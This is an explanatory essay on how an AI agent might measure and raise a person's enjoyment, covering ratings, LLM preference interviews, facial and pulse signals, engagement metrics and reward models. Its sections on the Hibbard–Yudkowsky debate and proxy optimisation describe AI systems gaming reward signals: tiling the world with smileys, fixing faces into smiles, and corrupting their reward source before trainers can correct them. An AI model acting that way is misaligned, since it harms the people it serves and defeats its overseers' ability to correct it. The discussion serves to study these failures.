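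Prati and Senik look for rescaling by comparing how people rated a period at the time with how they rate it now. If Mara rates her May swim 7 when the agent asks about it in September, a stricter scale or a faulty memory could explain the change. In *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, Prati and Senik analysed surveys of more than 60,000 adults and found that people on average understated their past happiness. Their newer method tries to allow for memory errors. In the resulting reconstruction, Americans' well-being, which had appeared flat since the 1950s, rose substantially by the early 2000s. But the reconstruction assumes rescaling, so it cannot show that adaptation played no part.

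### Which one was better?

Instead of using the scale, Mara can say which of two Saturdays she enjoyed more. The agent records each answer, such as "boat over museum", and can later convert the answers into scores.

To find out whether a change makes a game more fun, game researchers can ask players to rate each version or to play both and say which was more fun. Yannakakis and Martínez (2015) argue in *Ratings are Overrated!* that rating questionnaires have fundamental methodological flaws beyond the usual problems with self-reports, and that findings from several fields cast doubt on their reliability. They recommend asking people to rank the options instead. A player who never rates anything above 6 can still say that the second version was more fun, and researchers don't need to know whether her 6 means the same as another player's 8.

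The argument doesn't show that researchers should throw away ratings they already have. *Ranking and Rating Rankings and Ratings* proves that even if people distort their scores in unknown and arbitrary ways, some methods that use the scores do better than any method that uses only the ranking, as long as the distortion preserves the order.

Comparisons also don't show whether a person enjoyed either option. If Mara disliked both the museum and the boat but preferred the museum, an agent that has only her ranking will still book the museum. The agent can't tell whether she preferred it slightly or enormously, either. And because people usually do one thing after another, she is comparing a recent experience with a memory of an earlier one.

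Comparisons also take many questions, since 20 Saturdays make 190 pairs. One shortcut is to have people pick the best and worst of several items, but *Baby Bear* (2024), a study of how to collect human judgements for training language models, finds that a repeated version of this is effective but too costly for large tasks. A questioner with limited time has to choose which comparisons to ask for. The simplest policy is to keep comparing new options with the current favourite. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) explains that this search can get stuck on an option that beats everything similar to it while something better lies elsewhere. If Mara's favourite so far is a beach, the agent might spend all summer comparing beaches. The remedy is to also ask about options whose appeal is still uncertain, but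 only two of the methods in the paper's review did so.

### Interviews by language models

An interview gives Mara more room to answer. Someone who says she enjoys articles about tennis may follow the professional circuit or want to improve her serve, and one follow-up question will usually show which. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 ask the questions in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. GPT-4 is a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it.

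Li and colleagues treat eliciting preferences as a trade-off between the time and effort it takes the user and how closely the resulting predictions match her choices. They tested three kinds of interview conducted by GPT-4. In the first, participants said whether they were interested in cases GPT-4 had invented, such as an article about fusion cuisine. In the second they answered yes-or-no questions, and in the third they answered open questions about their hobbies and why they liked them. For comparison, other participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences, and in one part of the study some labelled real articles instead.

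The experiment had 388 participants and covered three topics: which online articles people wanted to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Each participant had up to five minutes for the interview or the alternative. They then answered new questions, and GPT-4 predicted the probability of each answer from what they had told it. If GPT-4 gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the participant said yes and 0.2 when they said no.

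Interviews beat the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons on this score, and in seven of ten when the measure also rewarded learning quickly. The yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs in all three subjects, though the study was too small to establish this for the bread question. For articles, interviews also significantly outperformed labelling. People generally found interviews no more demanding than writing a paragraph. The gains were modest, but GPT-4's only instruction was to ask informative questions that were easy to answer.

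A more systematic interviewer would calculate which question to ask. Suppose Mara has told her agent that she loved three hikes this spring, and her sister came on all of them. The agent considers two explanations, that Mara likes hiking and that she likes hiking with her sister, and gives each a probability of one half. It then drafts some questions and estimates how likely Mara would be to say yes under each explanation. The value of a question is

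information gained = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the answer

where uncertainty is measured in bits, and two equally likely explanations amount to one bit.

"Did you enjoy the ridge walk in May?" gains nothing, because her sister was there and both explanations predict a yes. "Would you enjoy that walk on your own?" is much better. The agent estimates a 90% chance of a yes if Mara likes hiking in general and a 20% chance if she likes hiking with her sister, so the question is worth about 0.40 bits. It asks, and Mara says no, she would get bored by lunchtime. The probability of the second explanation rises to

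(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89

The agent then considers a possibility it had overlooked, that Mara simply likes being with her sister and the hills have nothing to do with it. It asks about the evening in April when the two of them went to the cinema, and Mara says it was fine but they hardly talked. Her answer suggests that the walking matters because it gives them time to talk, and that a long train journey together might do just as well. The agent could not have discovered this by calculating over its first two explanations, because it had to think of a third.

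The most informative question isn't always the most useful. If Mara's sister is free every Saturday this month, the agent can book a hike for two without asking whether Mara would enjoy going alone.

Several groups have combined this kind of calculation with language models. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes the earlier system PEBOL, in which a language model writes the questions and a separate statistical procedure guides their topics. *BED-LLM* (2025) tests a method for choosing informative questions about people's taste in films. The method writes its guess about a user's tastes as a paragraph, which is more flexible than a fixed list of explanations but harder to assign probabilities to. It led to better-rated recommendations than prompting a model to ask questions, and it helped most when the questions and answers came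 from different kinds of model.

The users in that experiment were language models playing people with particular tastes, and another language model rated the recommendations without anyone watching a film. Li and colleagues had also tried simulated users, and found that they imitated people well on articles and email addresses but not on the ethics of stealing bread. *BED-LLM* could not test how well simulated users would imitate someone enjoying a film.

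Another risk is that the interviewer has favourite topics. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) studies how different language models' preferences for certain kinds of information affect an interview. It uses a simulation that leaves out the wording of questions and answers to isolate these preferences. An agent that always preferred to ask about scenery and food might never have asked Mara who else was on the hike.

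The agent also has to decide what to write down at the end. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) compares its method with a model that follows written instructions to finish with a profile of the user's preferences. The profile lists each preference with a value from 1 to 5 and what the user said that supports it, and leaves out anything without evidence. Keeping the evidence is useful because Mara can correct the entry on hiking if the agent has misread her. But it's still unclear what a 4 means, and now the agent chooses the number instead of Mara.

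### What matters to her about it

Once the agent knows that Mara likes hiking with her sister, it can book more hikes. If it also knew what she valued about the hikes, it could plan days that neither sister had thought of.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes a method called Moral Graph Elicitation. People answer questions about a particular situation, and the process turns their answers into values cards, each of which describes something a person cares about when choosing in that kind of situation. The paper distinguishes values from preferences, goals and norms. "I'd rather hike than see a film" is a preference, whereas Mara's values card might describe paying attention to whether she and her sister have time for a conversation to wander. The agent could use that card to judge a canoe trip or an afternoon of picking apples.

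People then say whether one card is wiser than another in the same context. Their answers form a moral graph, in which each link records a context and two cards, the second judged wiser than the first. The paper proposes the method for whole populations and for much weightier questions than those about weekends. It raises the worry that powerful systems that only follow their operators' orders will end up, among other things, creating addictive products.

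The cards would help Mara most when her preferences are a poor guide to anything new. But an agent that followed a card could also do something other than what she asked for. If she thinks an honest conversation with her sister matters more than a pleasant one, the agent could give her a Saturday that she considers worthwhile but doesn't enjoy.

### Feeds that take instructions

Mara could also tell the system what she wants. Some recommendation feeds let users do this in ordinary language, so someone tired of political arguments can ask for calm videos about the sea.

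OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) describes such a feed for Sora, a video app that has been unavailable since April 2026. Users could tell the algorithm "exactly what you're in the mood for", a feature OpenAI called steerable ranking. The company said it thought creativity and active participation were what made the app joyful, and it wanted to encourage them over passive scrolling. But the system could also use what people viewed, liked, commented on and remixed, as well as their ChatGPT history unless they turned that off.

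These signals can disagree with the instructions. If Mara asks for calm videos about the sea but watches every video of a car crash to the end, the ranking has to favor either what she wrote or what she watched. *The Sora feed philosophy* does not explain how the ranking settled such conflicts and gives no evidence on whether people who wrote instructions enjoyed the feed more.

Mara can read a written instruction, change it and notice when the feed doesn't follow it, but she has to think of everything to put in it herself. People had the same task when they wrote the paragraph in Li and colleagues' experiment. In the email part of that study, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with these paragraphs than with no information about the writers.

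### Can people say what they enjoy?

That result might have been a fluke, but Li and colleagues also noticed that some participants had described their preferences wrongly. One wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. If people can be wrong about this, they can surely be wrong about what they enjoy, and some critics would conclude that asking them is a waste of time. Mara may feel something clearly and still not know what caused it, like the drinkers who liked a drink better after a smile they had not noticed.

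The email example suggests that this objection is much more damaging to general descriptions and explanations than to reports about a particular hour. The participant could not write down a correct rule, but had no trouble judging an actual address. Mara may likewise say that she hates crowds and then have a wonderful time at a street festival. An agent that relied on her rule would never take her to one, but if it asked her during a festival, it would soon learn that she was enjoying herself.

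A second reply is that Kaiser and Oswald could not have used people's answers to predict so many resignations and separations if people had no idea how they felt. The predictions do show that the answers contain information, but job satisfaction is broader than enjoyment of an afternoon, and people leave jobs for reasons other than not enjoying them.

The evidence from interviews is weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues asked participants whether they would like to read an article, based on its title and a short description, but did not have them read it and report whether they enjoyed it. GPT-4 was therefore predicting people's own predictions, which are often wrong. If Mara mistakenly believes that she loves hiking, she will say so in both the interview and the test, and the agent's prediction will be scored as correct.

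To catch that kind of mistake, the agent has to ask her about hikes while she is on them. It could suggest one hike with her sister and one without, and message her a few times during each. Two hikes is a small sample, and rain on one could explain the whole difference in her answers, but at least those answers would be about the hikes rather than her idea of herself as a hiker.

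## Inferring enjoyment from faces, bodies and behaviour

Because messages interrupt Mara's hikes, the agent can send only a few and has to guess how she felt the rest of the time. Designers therefore look for signals that people give off without being asked. A camera can record Mara's face many times a second, a watch can follow her pulse all day, and an app can log how long she watches each video.

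The agent still has to work out from these signals whether Mara is enjoying herself. A signal may be unreliable from the start, as her smile would be if she smiled mostly out of politeness. Or it may be reliable only until a system tries to increase it. Better cameras might help with the first problem but not with the second, which was central to a long argument between two writers on AI, Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

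### Hibbard's proposal

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) suggested that machines far more intelligent than people, then a distant prospect, could be made safe by giving them a basic value that would make them care about people. Animals learn how to behave from basic values such as eating and avoiding pain. Hibbard thought that fixed laws, such as the one forbidding the novelist Isaac Asimov's robots to injure a human being, were always ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" in them.

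His plan had two stages. First, fairly simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the finished recogniser permanently into a more intelligent machine, which would get a positive reward when people seemed happy and a negative one when they seemed unhappy. This machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness and count the predictions as rewards, so a treat that made people unhappy the next day should not score well.

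Hibbard warned against reducing people's happiness to one number, such as an average. If three people rate their happiness 9, 8 and 2, the average is about 6.3, and the death of the third person raises it to 8.5. He wanted the machine to be more like a mother who values each of her children and concentrates on whichever one needs her.

In 2003 Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces would also satisfy the machine. He said the machine would appear to work until it had the power to replace people with mannequins. Hibbard (2003) replied that an intelligent mind would come to equate happiness with things like friends, freedom and enough to eat. He gave the example of a baby, which starts by responding to warmth, milk and smiles, and whose simple values grow into a rich set of values about its mother. He added that he loved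 the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it had never made him think of "replacing her with a doll and a tape recording".

The comparison proves less than Hibbard wanted. He cares about his wife as well as the sound she makes because of something in the way people develop. A machine could have an equally good model of her and use it only to work out how to keep the sound going.

### The smiley-face objection

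The argument resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that quoted Hibbard's plan. He asked whether a powerful machine of this kind would leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". He also told a story about the US Army, which he repeats in *Magical Categories* while admitting that it may not be true. In the story, researchers took 200 photographs of woodland, half of them with camouflaged tanks. They trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, on 100 of the photographs, and it sorted the other 100 perfectly. On the Pentagon's own photographs, however, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty woods on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

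Hibbard complained by email that he had never proposed a network like the Army's. He wrote that anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser that was better than people at reading faces, and that tiny smileys would not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of making contradictory assumptions by imagining a machine intelligent enough to control a galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

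Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell the two apart. But a computer can tell any two photographs apart just by comparing them. To decide whether a new picture belongs with the ones that earned a reward, it needs a rule, and many different rules will always fit the examples it learned from.

Suppose pictures have only four pixels, each black or white. There are 16 possible pictures and 2^16 = 65,536 ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. If a trainer labels ten of the pictures, each of the other six could still be either, so 2^6 = 64 ways of sorting the pictures fit all her labels. Yudkowsky's own example is a black-and-white image with 256 pixels on each side, which allows 2^65,536 possible pictures. No trainer could label more than a tiny fraction of those, so the result depends on how the machine generalises.

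Training pictures of smiling people, frowning people, cats and boats would fit the rule "reward human smiles", but they might also fit "reward anything with this curved shape". A machine that had learned the second rule would get its reward by making smileys, even if it could distinguish a smiley from a person.

The trainers might not find out in time to correct the machine. As Yudkowsky had pointed out a few days earlier, a young machine cannot cover the galaxy with smileys, so nobody gets a chance to tell it that smileys don't count. Once it is able to, the enormous number of smileys far outweighs people's frowns.

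Hibbard answered that people routinely agree on classifications, which is how they understand each other, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to classify as they do. By then he had also given up the idea of a permanent recogniser. In a design he published in 2004, one set of processes keeps learning what people and their happiness look like, and is rewarded when people agree with it. Another set learns how to act, and is rewarded for the happiness that the first set recognises.

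Yudkowsky thought the same problem would remain, since the machine would now need to recognise agreement and might accept tiny speakers playing "Yes! Good job!" as agreement.

### A perfect recogniser

*Magical Categories* also considers a recogniser that accepts every human expression Hibbard would call a smile and rejects everything else. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, but once it was powerful enough, it could fix their faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. This is a more serious problem for the 2001 plan than the smileys are, because better recognition would not prevent it.

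Hibbard later addressed this kind of failure in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which describes the problem of "corrupting the reward generator", in which a system alters whatever produces its rewards, here the people themselves. He proposes that the system should learn human values statistically and evaluate outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another. People today could then judge a future full of fixed smiles, and they would presumably hate it, however cheerful its people looked.

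Hibbard's confidence about recognition, though, looks more reasonable now than it did in 2006. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, an essay about GPT-4, argues that the model can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an average person, at least in text. GPT-4 also generally does what people intend, even when their words leave something out. If so, a system can learn much of the human consensus that Hibbard relied on. Yudkowsky is right that examples alone do not force a machine to generalise as people do, but it does not follow that a machine will usually pick a bizarre alternative.

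The essay distinguishes this from getting an AI to care about the values it can identify. It also says that Yudkowsky and his colleagues never thought AI would fail to understand human values. According to the essay, they did expect those values to be hard to write down as a goal, which is the point in dispute. Hibbard's plan needed the machine to pursue human happiness as well as recognise it, and nothing he wrote in 2006 showed that recognising happiness would lead the machine to pursue it.

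Yudkowsky's predictions about the galaxy need further assumptions, including a machine that nobody can stop. Mara's agent could go wrong in the same way with only a phone. If it earns a reward for every smile the camera records, it may learn that she always smiles when someone takes her picture. Mara would then spend her Saturdays stopping for photographs, even though the recogniser would identify every smile correctly.

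### Faces and pulses as rewards

Researchers have tried much smaller versions of Hibbard's idea. In 2018 Natasha Jaques and colleagues recorded people's faces as they looked at a computer model's sketches, then adjusted the model to produce sketches predicted to elicit more positive expressions. People later rated the new sketches more highly and showed more positive expressions. The ratings matter more for Mara's agent, because they show that training on facial expressions produced sketches people also said they liked. But people have little reason to hide what they think of a computer's drawing, and a sketch has few ways to change a viewer's expression other than by pleasing or disappointing her.

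In *Visceral Machines*, Daniel McDuff and Ashish Kapoor measured people's pulses in a driving simulator and trained a model to predict the bodily reaction from what the driver could see. A simulated car then received this prediction as an extra reward while it learned to drive. With this reward, the car learned faster and had fewer collisions during training.

This reward was useful because a driver's body reacts to danger, which a car should avoid. But Mara's pulse also rises when she walks uphill, gets into cold water or sees her sister at the station. An agent that always tried to keep her calm would cancel the swim, while one that tried to excite her might put her in danger on the motorway. Her pulse shows that something is affecting her, but the agent needs other evidence to tell whether she likes it.

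*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies facial feedback within TAMER, a framework in which a person trains an agent by judging what it does. It cites earlier projects that used facial expressions to train user interfaces, and used reinforcement learning to adapt a robot's humour. Facial feedback could save a trainer from pressing a button after every move. But a trainer may also laugh with real enjoyment when the agent walks off a cliff. An agent that took her laughter as praise would learn to repeat the fall, which would be correct if its only goal were to amuse her.

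### How much a face reveals

These experiments all depend on a link between what people feel and what their faces or bodies do. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the research on facial expressions. They found that people smile when they are happy and scowl when they are angry more often than chance. But people often feel these emotions without making the expected face, and they make the same faces for other reasons. How they express an emotion also varies with culture and situation. The review was about emotions in general, but the same difficulty applies to enjoyment.

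Even a weak link gives the agent some information. Suppose Mara enjoys half the minutes of her Saturday, and smiles in 40% of the minutes she enjoys and 20% of the others. When the agent sees her smile, the probability that she is enjoying herself is

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.67

When she isn't smiling, the probability that she is enjoying herself is still about 0.43, because she enjoys many minutes without smiling. The agent would do better than by tossing a coin, and over many days the small advantages might add up.

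Observing more smiles will not correct an agent's estimate of enjoyment if some activities make people smile for other reasons. Mara might enjoy 55 minutes of an hour with a good novel and smile for two of them. At lunch with her boss, she might smile for 25 minutes and enjoy ten. If the agent relied on her smiles, watching a hundred such lunches would make it more confident in the false conclusion that she loves them.

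The agent could learn what Mara's own expressions mean. She might rate her enjoyment several times a day for a few weeks while the camera was running, and the agent could discover that she frowns when she is absorbed in a book. This would be much better than assuming that her expressions mean what they mean for the average person. But the agent would repeat any mistakes in her ratings, and it might misread her when she did something new. If she had not sailed during those weeks, the agent would not know whether a frown at the tiller meant concentration or fear.

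Cameras have one clear advantage over ratings: people find it harder to control their faces than their answers. Mara might give her sister's choice of restaurant five stars out of loyalty while grimacing at every mouthful. That also gives her a reason not to want the camera there, because the software could reveal a reaction she had chosen to keep private.

The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions from their faces or other biometric data in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble cites the imbalance of power between employers and employees and serious concerns about the systems' scientific basis. The ban does not cover an agent that Mara asks to plan her Saturday, but it would prevent an employer in the EU from using the same camera to infer whether she had enjoyed the office party.

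### When a longer session means less

Most recommendation systems learn from engagement rather than faces. Engagement is recorded behaviour such as clicks, time spent and return visits, which a platform collects automatically as people use it. Engineers usually adopt a version of the economists' assumption that people's choices show what they want, and so treat a longer session as a sign of a happier user.

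Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how inferring enjoyment from behaviour can go wrong even if a platform cares only about its users' happiness. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host refills it, although the guest may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

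Their model divides a user into two decision-makers. System 1 acts on impulse and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. If Mara is watching short videos, three properties of the videos determine what happens to her:

- Value, v, is how much system 2 gets from a video, on average, while it is still interested.
- Span, q, is the probability after each video that system 2 is still interested.
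- Moreishness, p, is the probability that a video appeals to system 1, which then starts the next one before system 2 can decide whether to leave.

Watching a video also takes time that Mara could spend on something else, and W is what she would get from that other use of the time.

Her session has two phases. In the first, system 2 is interested, and each video gives her a net benefit of v − W. Since her interest ends with probability 1 − q after each video, this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average. In the second phase she has had enough, but system 1 may keep her there. Each extra video costs her W and gives system 2 nothing. The chance of another one is p each time, so this phase lasts p/(1 − p) videos on average. Putting the phases together gives

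expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, system 2 does not open the app at all, and both quantities are zero.

The table compares four feeds with a value of 2 and a W of 1.

| Feed | Span | Moreishness | Expected length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
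| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Even harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both keep Mara watching for nine videos, so a platform that judges feeds by session length will rate them equally, even though she benefits nine times as much from the second. Compared with the original feed, the third nearly doubles the length of her session but cuts its benefit by four-fifths.

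Return visits would not settle the matter either. In this model, Mara opens the app whenever she expects to gain anything from it, so she will keep coming back to the third feed for a utility of 1.

Mara would watch 14 videos on the fourth feed if she opened it, but she would be worse off, so she stays away. With a span of 0.8, she stays away once moreishness passes 5/6, when the average session has reached ten videos. The platform would see sessions get steadily longer as it made its videos more moreish, and then Mara would stop opening the feed. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts. They prove that if a platform changes only moreishness, the setting that produces the longest sessions gives the user a utility of exactly zero.

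A moreish video isn't necessarily bad for Mara, because videos that are hard to stop watching may also be better. Suppose value rises with moreishness as 2 + 0.8p, and the span is still 0.8. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 then lengthens her session from five videos to six and raises her utility from 5 to 6. As p rises further, her sessions keep getting longer but her utility falls. When p is about 0.9, her sessions average between 13 and 14 videos and her utility is back to zero. The platform's measure would be a good guide to her utility only until p reached 0.5, and session lengths alone would not reveal where that point was.

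The same reasoning applies to the app's design. Autoplay makes it easier to keep watching without deciding to, which is unlikely to do much harm with some videos but matters much more with others.

The model assumes that the videos do not change over a session and that Mara can accurately estimate what she will get from the app. It also assigns utility only to system 2, which is an important omission for an agent whose goal is her enjoyment. If she laughs at a video that system 1 chose after system 2 had had enough, the laugh adds no utility. Sam Altman said that he was enjoying TikTok during his three-hour session, but the last two hours could still count as a loss under the model. A platform would need different models depending on whether it wanted to follow his feelings at the time or his opinion afterwards.

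### Never finding out what someone likes

Engagement can also mislead a platform when people have no trouble stopping. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models a system that repeatedly offers people a set of items, from which each person takes the best one or does something else. Most people prefer popular items, but a minority prefers niche ones. The system starts without data on who belongs to which group and can infer this only from their choices.

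Suppose Mara would get 3 units of enjoyment from a popular comedy, 9 from an obscure film about lighthouse keepers and 2 from going to bed. If the system offers her only comedies, she will pick one every evening. Her record will show perfect engagement, but she will never be able to show that she would have preferred the obscure film.

The paper finds that a system that optimises engagement can lose a great deal of utility. The alternative it proposes starts by recommending a mixture of popular and niche items. Because people can ignore whatever they don't want, the system can explore their tastes without losing much engagement. The more weight the platform puts on the future, the closer this policy comes to the best possible result on both engagement and utility. This is encouraging for Mara's agent, which could put one odd suggestion at the bottom of each list. But the result depends on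 the person recognising the better item when she sees it. If Mara would love the lighthouse film but its title puts her off, offering it to her won't help.

### What happens on real platforms

People report spending time on recommendations they do not want. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports two surveys on this, with 6,644 and 3,864 participants. The questions described everyday situations, such as watching a video at high speed or clicking on a product without buying it, so that participants did not have to interpret the researchers' terms. Nearly everyone had experienced hesitation, which means being unsure whether something was interesting and having to think about it. Many also described what the researchers call tolerance, which means continuing with an item after realising they did not want it. They associated tolerance with frustration,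 wasted time and less trust in the system.

A system that counts clicks will record tolerance as a success. Zou and colleagues looked for signs of tolerance in data from shopping and short-video platforms, and found that people who showed more of it were less active. Tolerance may not be the cause, since people losing interest in a platform for other reasons may also watch its videos half-heartedly. The researchers therefore ran an experiment on a video platform with millions of users, changing the training labels so that the recommender no longer treated tolerance as ordinary interest. The share of users who came back the next day rose by up to 0.67%. The gain is small, but the researchers consider it substantial for a platform of that size.

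The experiment supports the view that some clicks are worth less than others. It is weaker evidence that people enjoyed themselves more, because next-day retention is another measure of engagement. Zou and colleagues cite earlier research in which people returned to a system out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives.

The same research describes people who click on things to influence what they see next. Mara might press "like" on three videos about the sea without properly watching them, because she believes the feed will then show her fewer arguments. Those likes would be closer to an instruction than to a sign of enjoyment. A system that gave more weight to watching time than to likes would miss what she meant.

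Smitha Milli and colleagues compared engagement with people's stated preferences on Twitter. They collected the tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm had chosen for each participant and the tweets that the participant would have seen in chronological order. Participants then said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see it. The algorithm showed people more angry tweets and more hostility towards their political opponents, and participants did not prefer the political tweets it had selected. When the researchers reordered the tweets by stated preference, there was less hostility, but people may also have seen more views they already agreed with.

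The audit shows that engagement and stated preferences can favour different tweets on a real platform, but not that people would have enjoyed the reordered feed more. They judged individual tweets, and someone might say she does not want to see an infuriating post yet enjoy her evening more because of it.

### The case for counting clicks

Platforms have practical reasons for relying on behaviour. Hardly anyone answers surveys, and those who do may differ from those who don't. A new video may have thousands of viewers before one of them rates it. Platforms can also check predictions about clicks or return visits against what users do the next day, but they have no independent record of enjoyment to check survey answers against. Retention must also contain some information about what people think of a service, because many of them would eventually leave if they hated it.

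These are good arguments for using behaviour as evidence, but a platform can do that without making engagement its goal. It can ask a small number of viewers whether they enjoyed particular videos, then train a model to predict their answers from the content and their behaviour. It can then use the model to estimate every other viewer's answers and rank videos by those estimates. If viewers who replay a scene usually say they enjoyed it, while those who let autoplay run usually say they didn't, the model can give the two kinds of viewing time different weights. This approach fits the argument by Kleinberg and colleagues that even a small amount of additional data can help a platform learn what kind of content it has.

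Researchers at Meta have tested a survey measure of this kind, called Retentive Relevance, in which people say whether they would come back to the platform for similar content. They reported that it predicted next-day retention better than engagement signals or other survey measures, and that using it in the ranking system improved retention. So a survey can be useful even to a platform that judges its success by retention.

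But that question is about what people intend to do, and Mara might intend to return to something she does not enjoy, as she did with the arcade machine. An agent that cares about her enjoyment would have to ask whether she enjoyed the video soon after she watched it. It could ask only when her behaviour is hard to interpret. It would not need to ask why she turned off a video after two seconds, but if she asked for a video of the sea and then watched one of a car crash to the end, a question might be worth the interruption.

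## Training a system to raise an enjoyment score

If Mara answers enough questions, the agent will have a good deal of information about her past Saturdays, but it has to plan new ones. She has never compared a canoe trip with a pottery class, for example, so the agent needs a way to extend her answers to new cases. The usual way is to use a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score outcomes. Developers collect comparisons, fit the reward model to them, and then either search for outcomes that score highly or train a system to produce them. The training approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and companies use it to make chatbots give answers that people prefer.

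### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(Mara prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the boat and the museum have the same score, the formula gives a 50% chance that Mara will prefer the boat. If the boat scores 1 higher, the chance is about 73%, and if it scores 3 higher, about 95%.

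Training infers the scores from Mara's answers. The model starts with poor guesses. For each comparison, the training procedure calculates a penalty, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to her actual answer. When the model scores the boat 1 higher than the museum, the penalty is 0.31 if she preferred the boat and 1.31 if she preferred the museum. The procedure then adjusts the model to lower the total penalty. Because the model calculates its scores from a description of each option, it can also score a canoe trip she has never taken.

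Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. The scores, like the comparisons they come from, can't show whether Mara would enjoy any of the options.

The size of a gap also depends on how consistently she prefers something, which can differ from how strongly she prefers it. Suppose she picks a window seat on the train over an aisle seat 95% of the time, although she hardly cares, and picks a day on a boat over a day at the beach 73% of the time, because her choice depends heavily on the wind. The model will learn a gap of about 3 for the seats and 1 for the days out. An agent that added these up would choose a beach day with a window seat over a boat day with an aisle seat.

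Reward models also need a lot of data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reward models for chatbot answers did little better than chance until they had about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not help. Mara's 20 Saturdays would yield far fewer pairs than that, so developers pool answers from many people, and the model learns what those people tend to prefer. A model that learns about only a few features of an experience may need less data, and game researchers have made use of this.

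### Levels that suit the player

Games are convenient for trying the method because a program can build a new level in seconds and the player can say right away whether it was fun. In 2011, Georgios Yannakakis and Julian Togelius described a general approach called experience-driven procedural content generation, in which a program makes levels or other parts of a game and a model of the player's experience helps it choose which ones to use.

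They had already worked with Chris Pedersen on a version of Super Mario Bros. People played pairs of short levels that differed in features such as the number and width of the gaps Mario has to jump over, then said which level was more fun, or that both or neither were fun. Small neural networks learned to predict the answers from the features of the level and how the person had played. The networks were better at predicting which level frustrated people than which one people found fun.

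In a follow-up led by Noor Shaker, the researchers used models like these to choose level settings for each player, so a fast player could get a different level from a slow one. They tested the method on people and on computer-controlled players. Tests with computer-controlled players could show that the search found settings with high predicted fun, but people had to play the levels to show whether they were actually fun.

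The search was fairly safe because it had few settings to vary. If gaps can be two to six tiles wide and players have tried every width, the program may choose the wrong width for Mara, but it can't choose one that no player has tried.

Language models remove that restriction. MarioGPT, which Shyam Sudhakaran and colleagues introduced in 2023, writes levels in response to requests such as "many pipes, some enemies". Its designers searched for levels that differed from one another, not for enjoyable ones. Someone could add a reward model trained on players' reports of enjoyment, but the system might then find levels quite unlike any that players had judged, and the reward model's scores for those levels would be little more than guesses.

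### When the score leaves something out

A system that tries to raise a score can cause harm even if the score is accurate about everything it covers. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so the robot can often increase one by reducing another.

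Suppose Mara has ten free hours on Saturday. She enjoys planned activities and she enjoys having nothing to do, but each extra hour of either adds less than the one before. If x is the number of planned hours and y the number she has to herself, then

enjoyment = √x + √y, where x + y = 10

The agent's score is only √x, because nobody thought to ask her about free time.

| Planned hours | Free hours | Agent's score | Mara's enjoyment |
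|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.73 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The agent's score and her enjoyment rise together for the first five hours it fills, so anyone who checked in the first few weeks would conclude that it was working. After that, every hour it fills lowers her enjoyment. The tenth raises the score by 0.16 and lowers her enjoyment by 0.84.

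Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible value. If Mara had even ten free minutes left, the agent could raise its score by filling them. This is not always a disaster, because free time can't fall below zero, and Mara enjoys a Saturday with all ten hours planned exactly as much as one with none planned.

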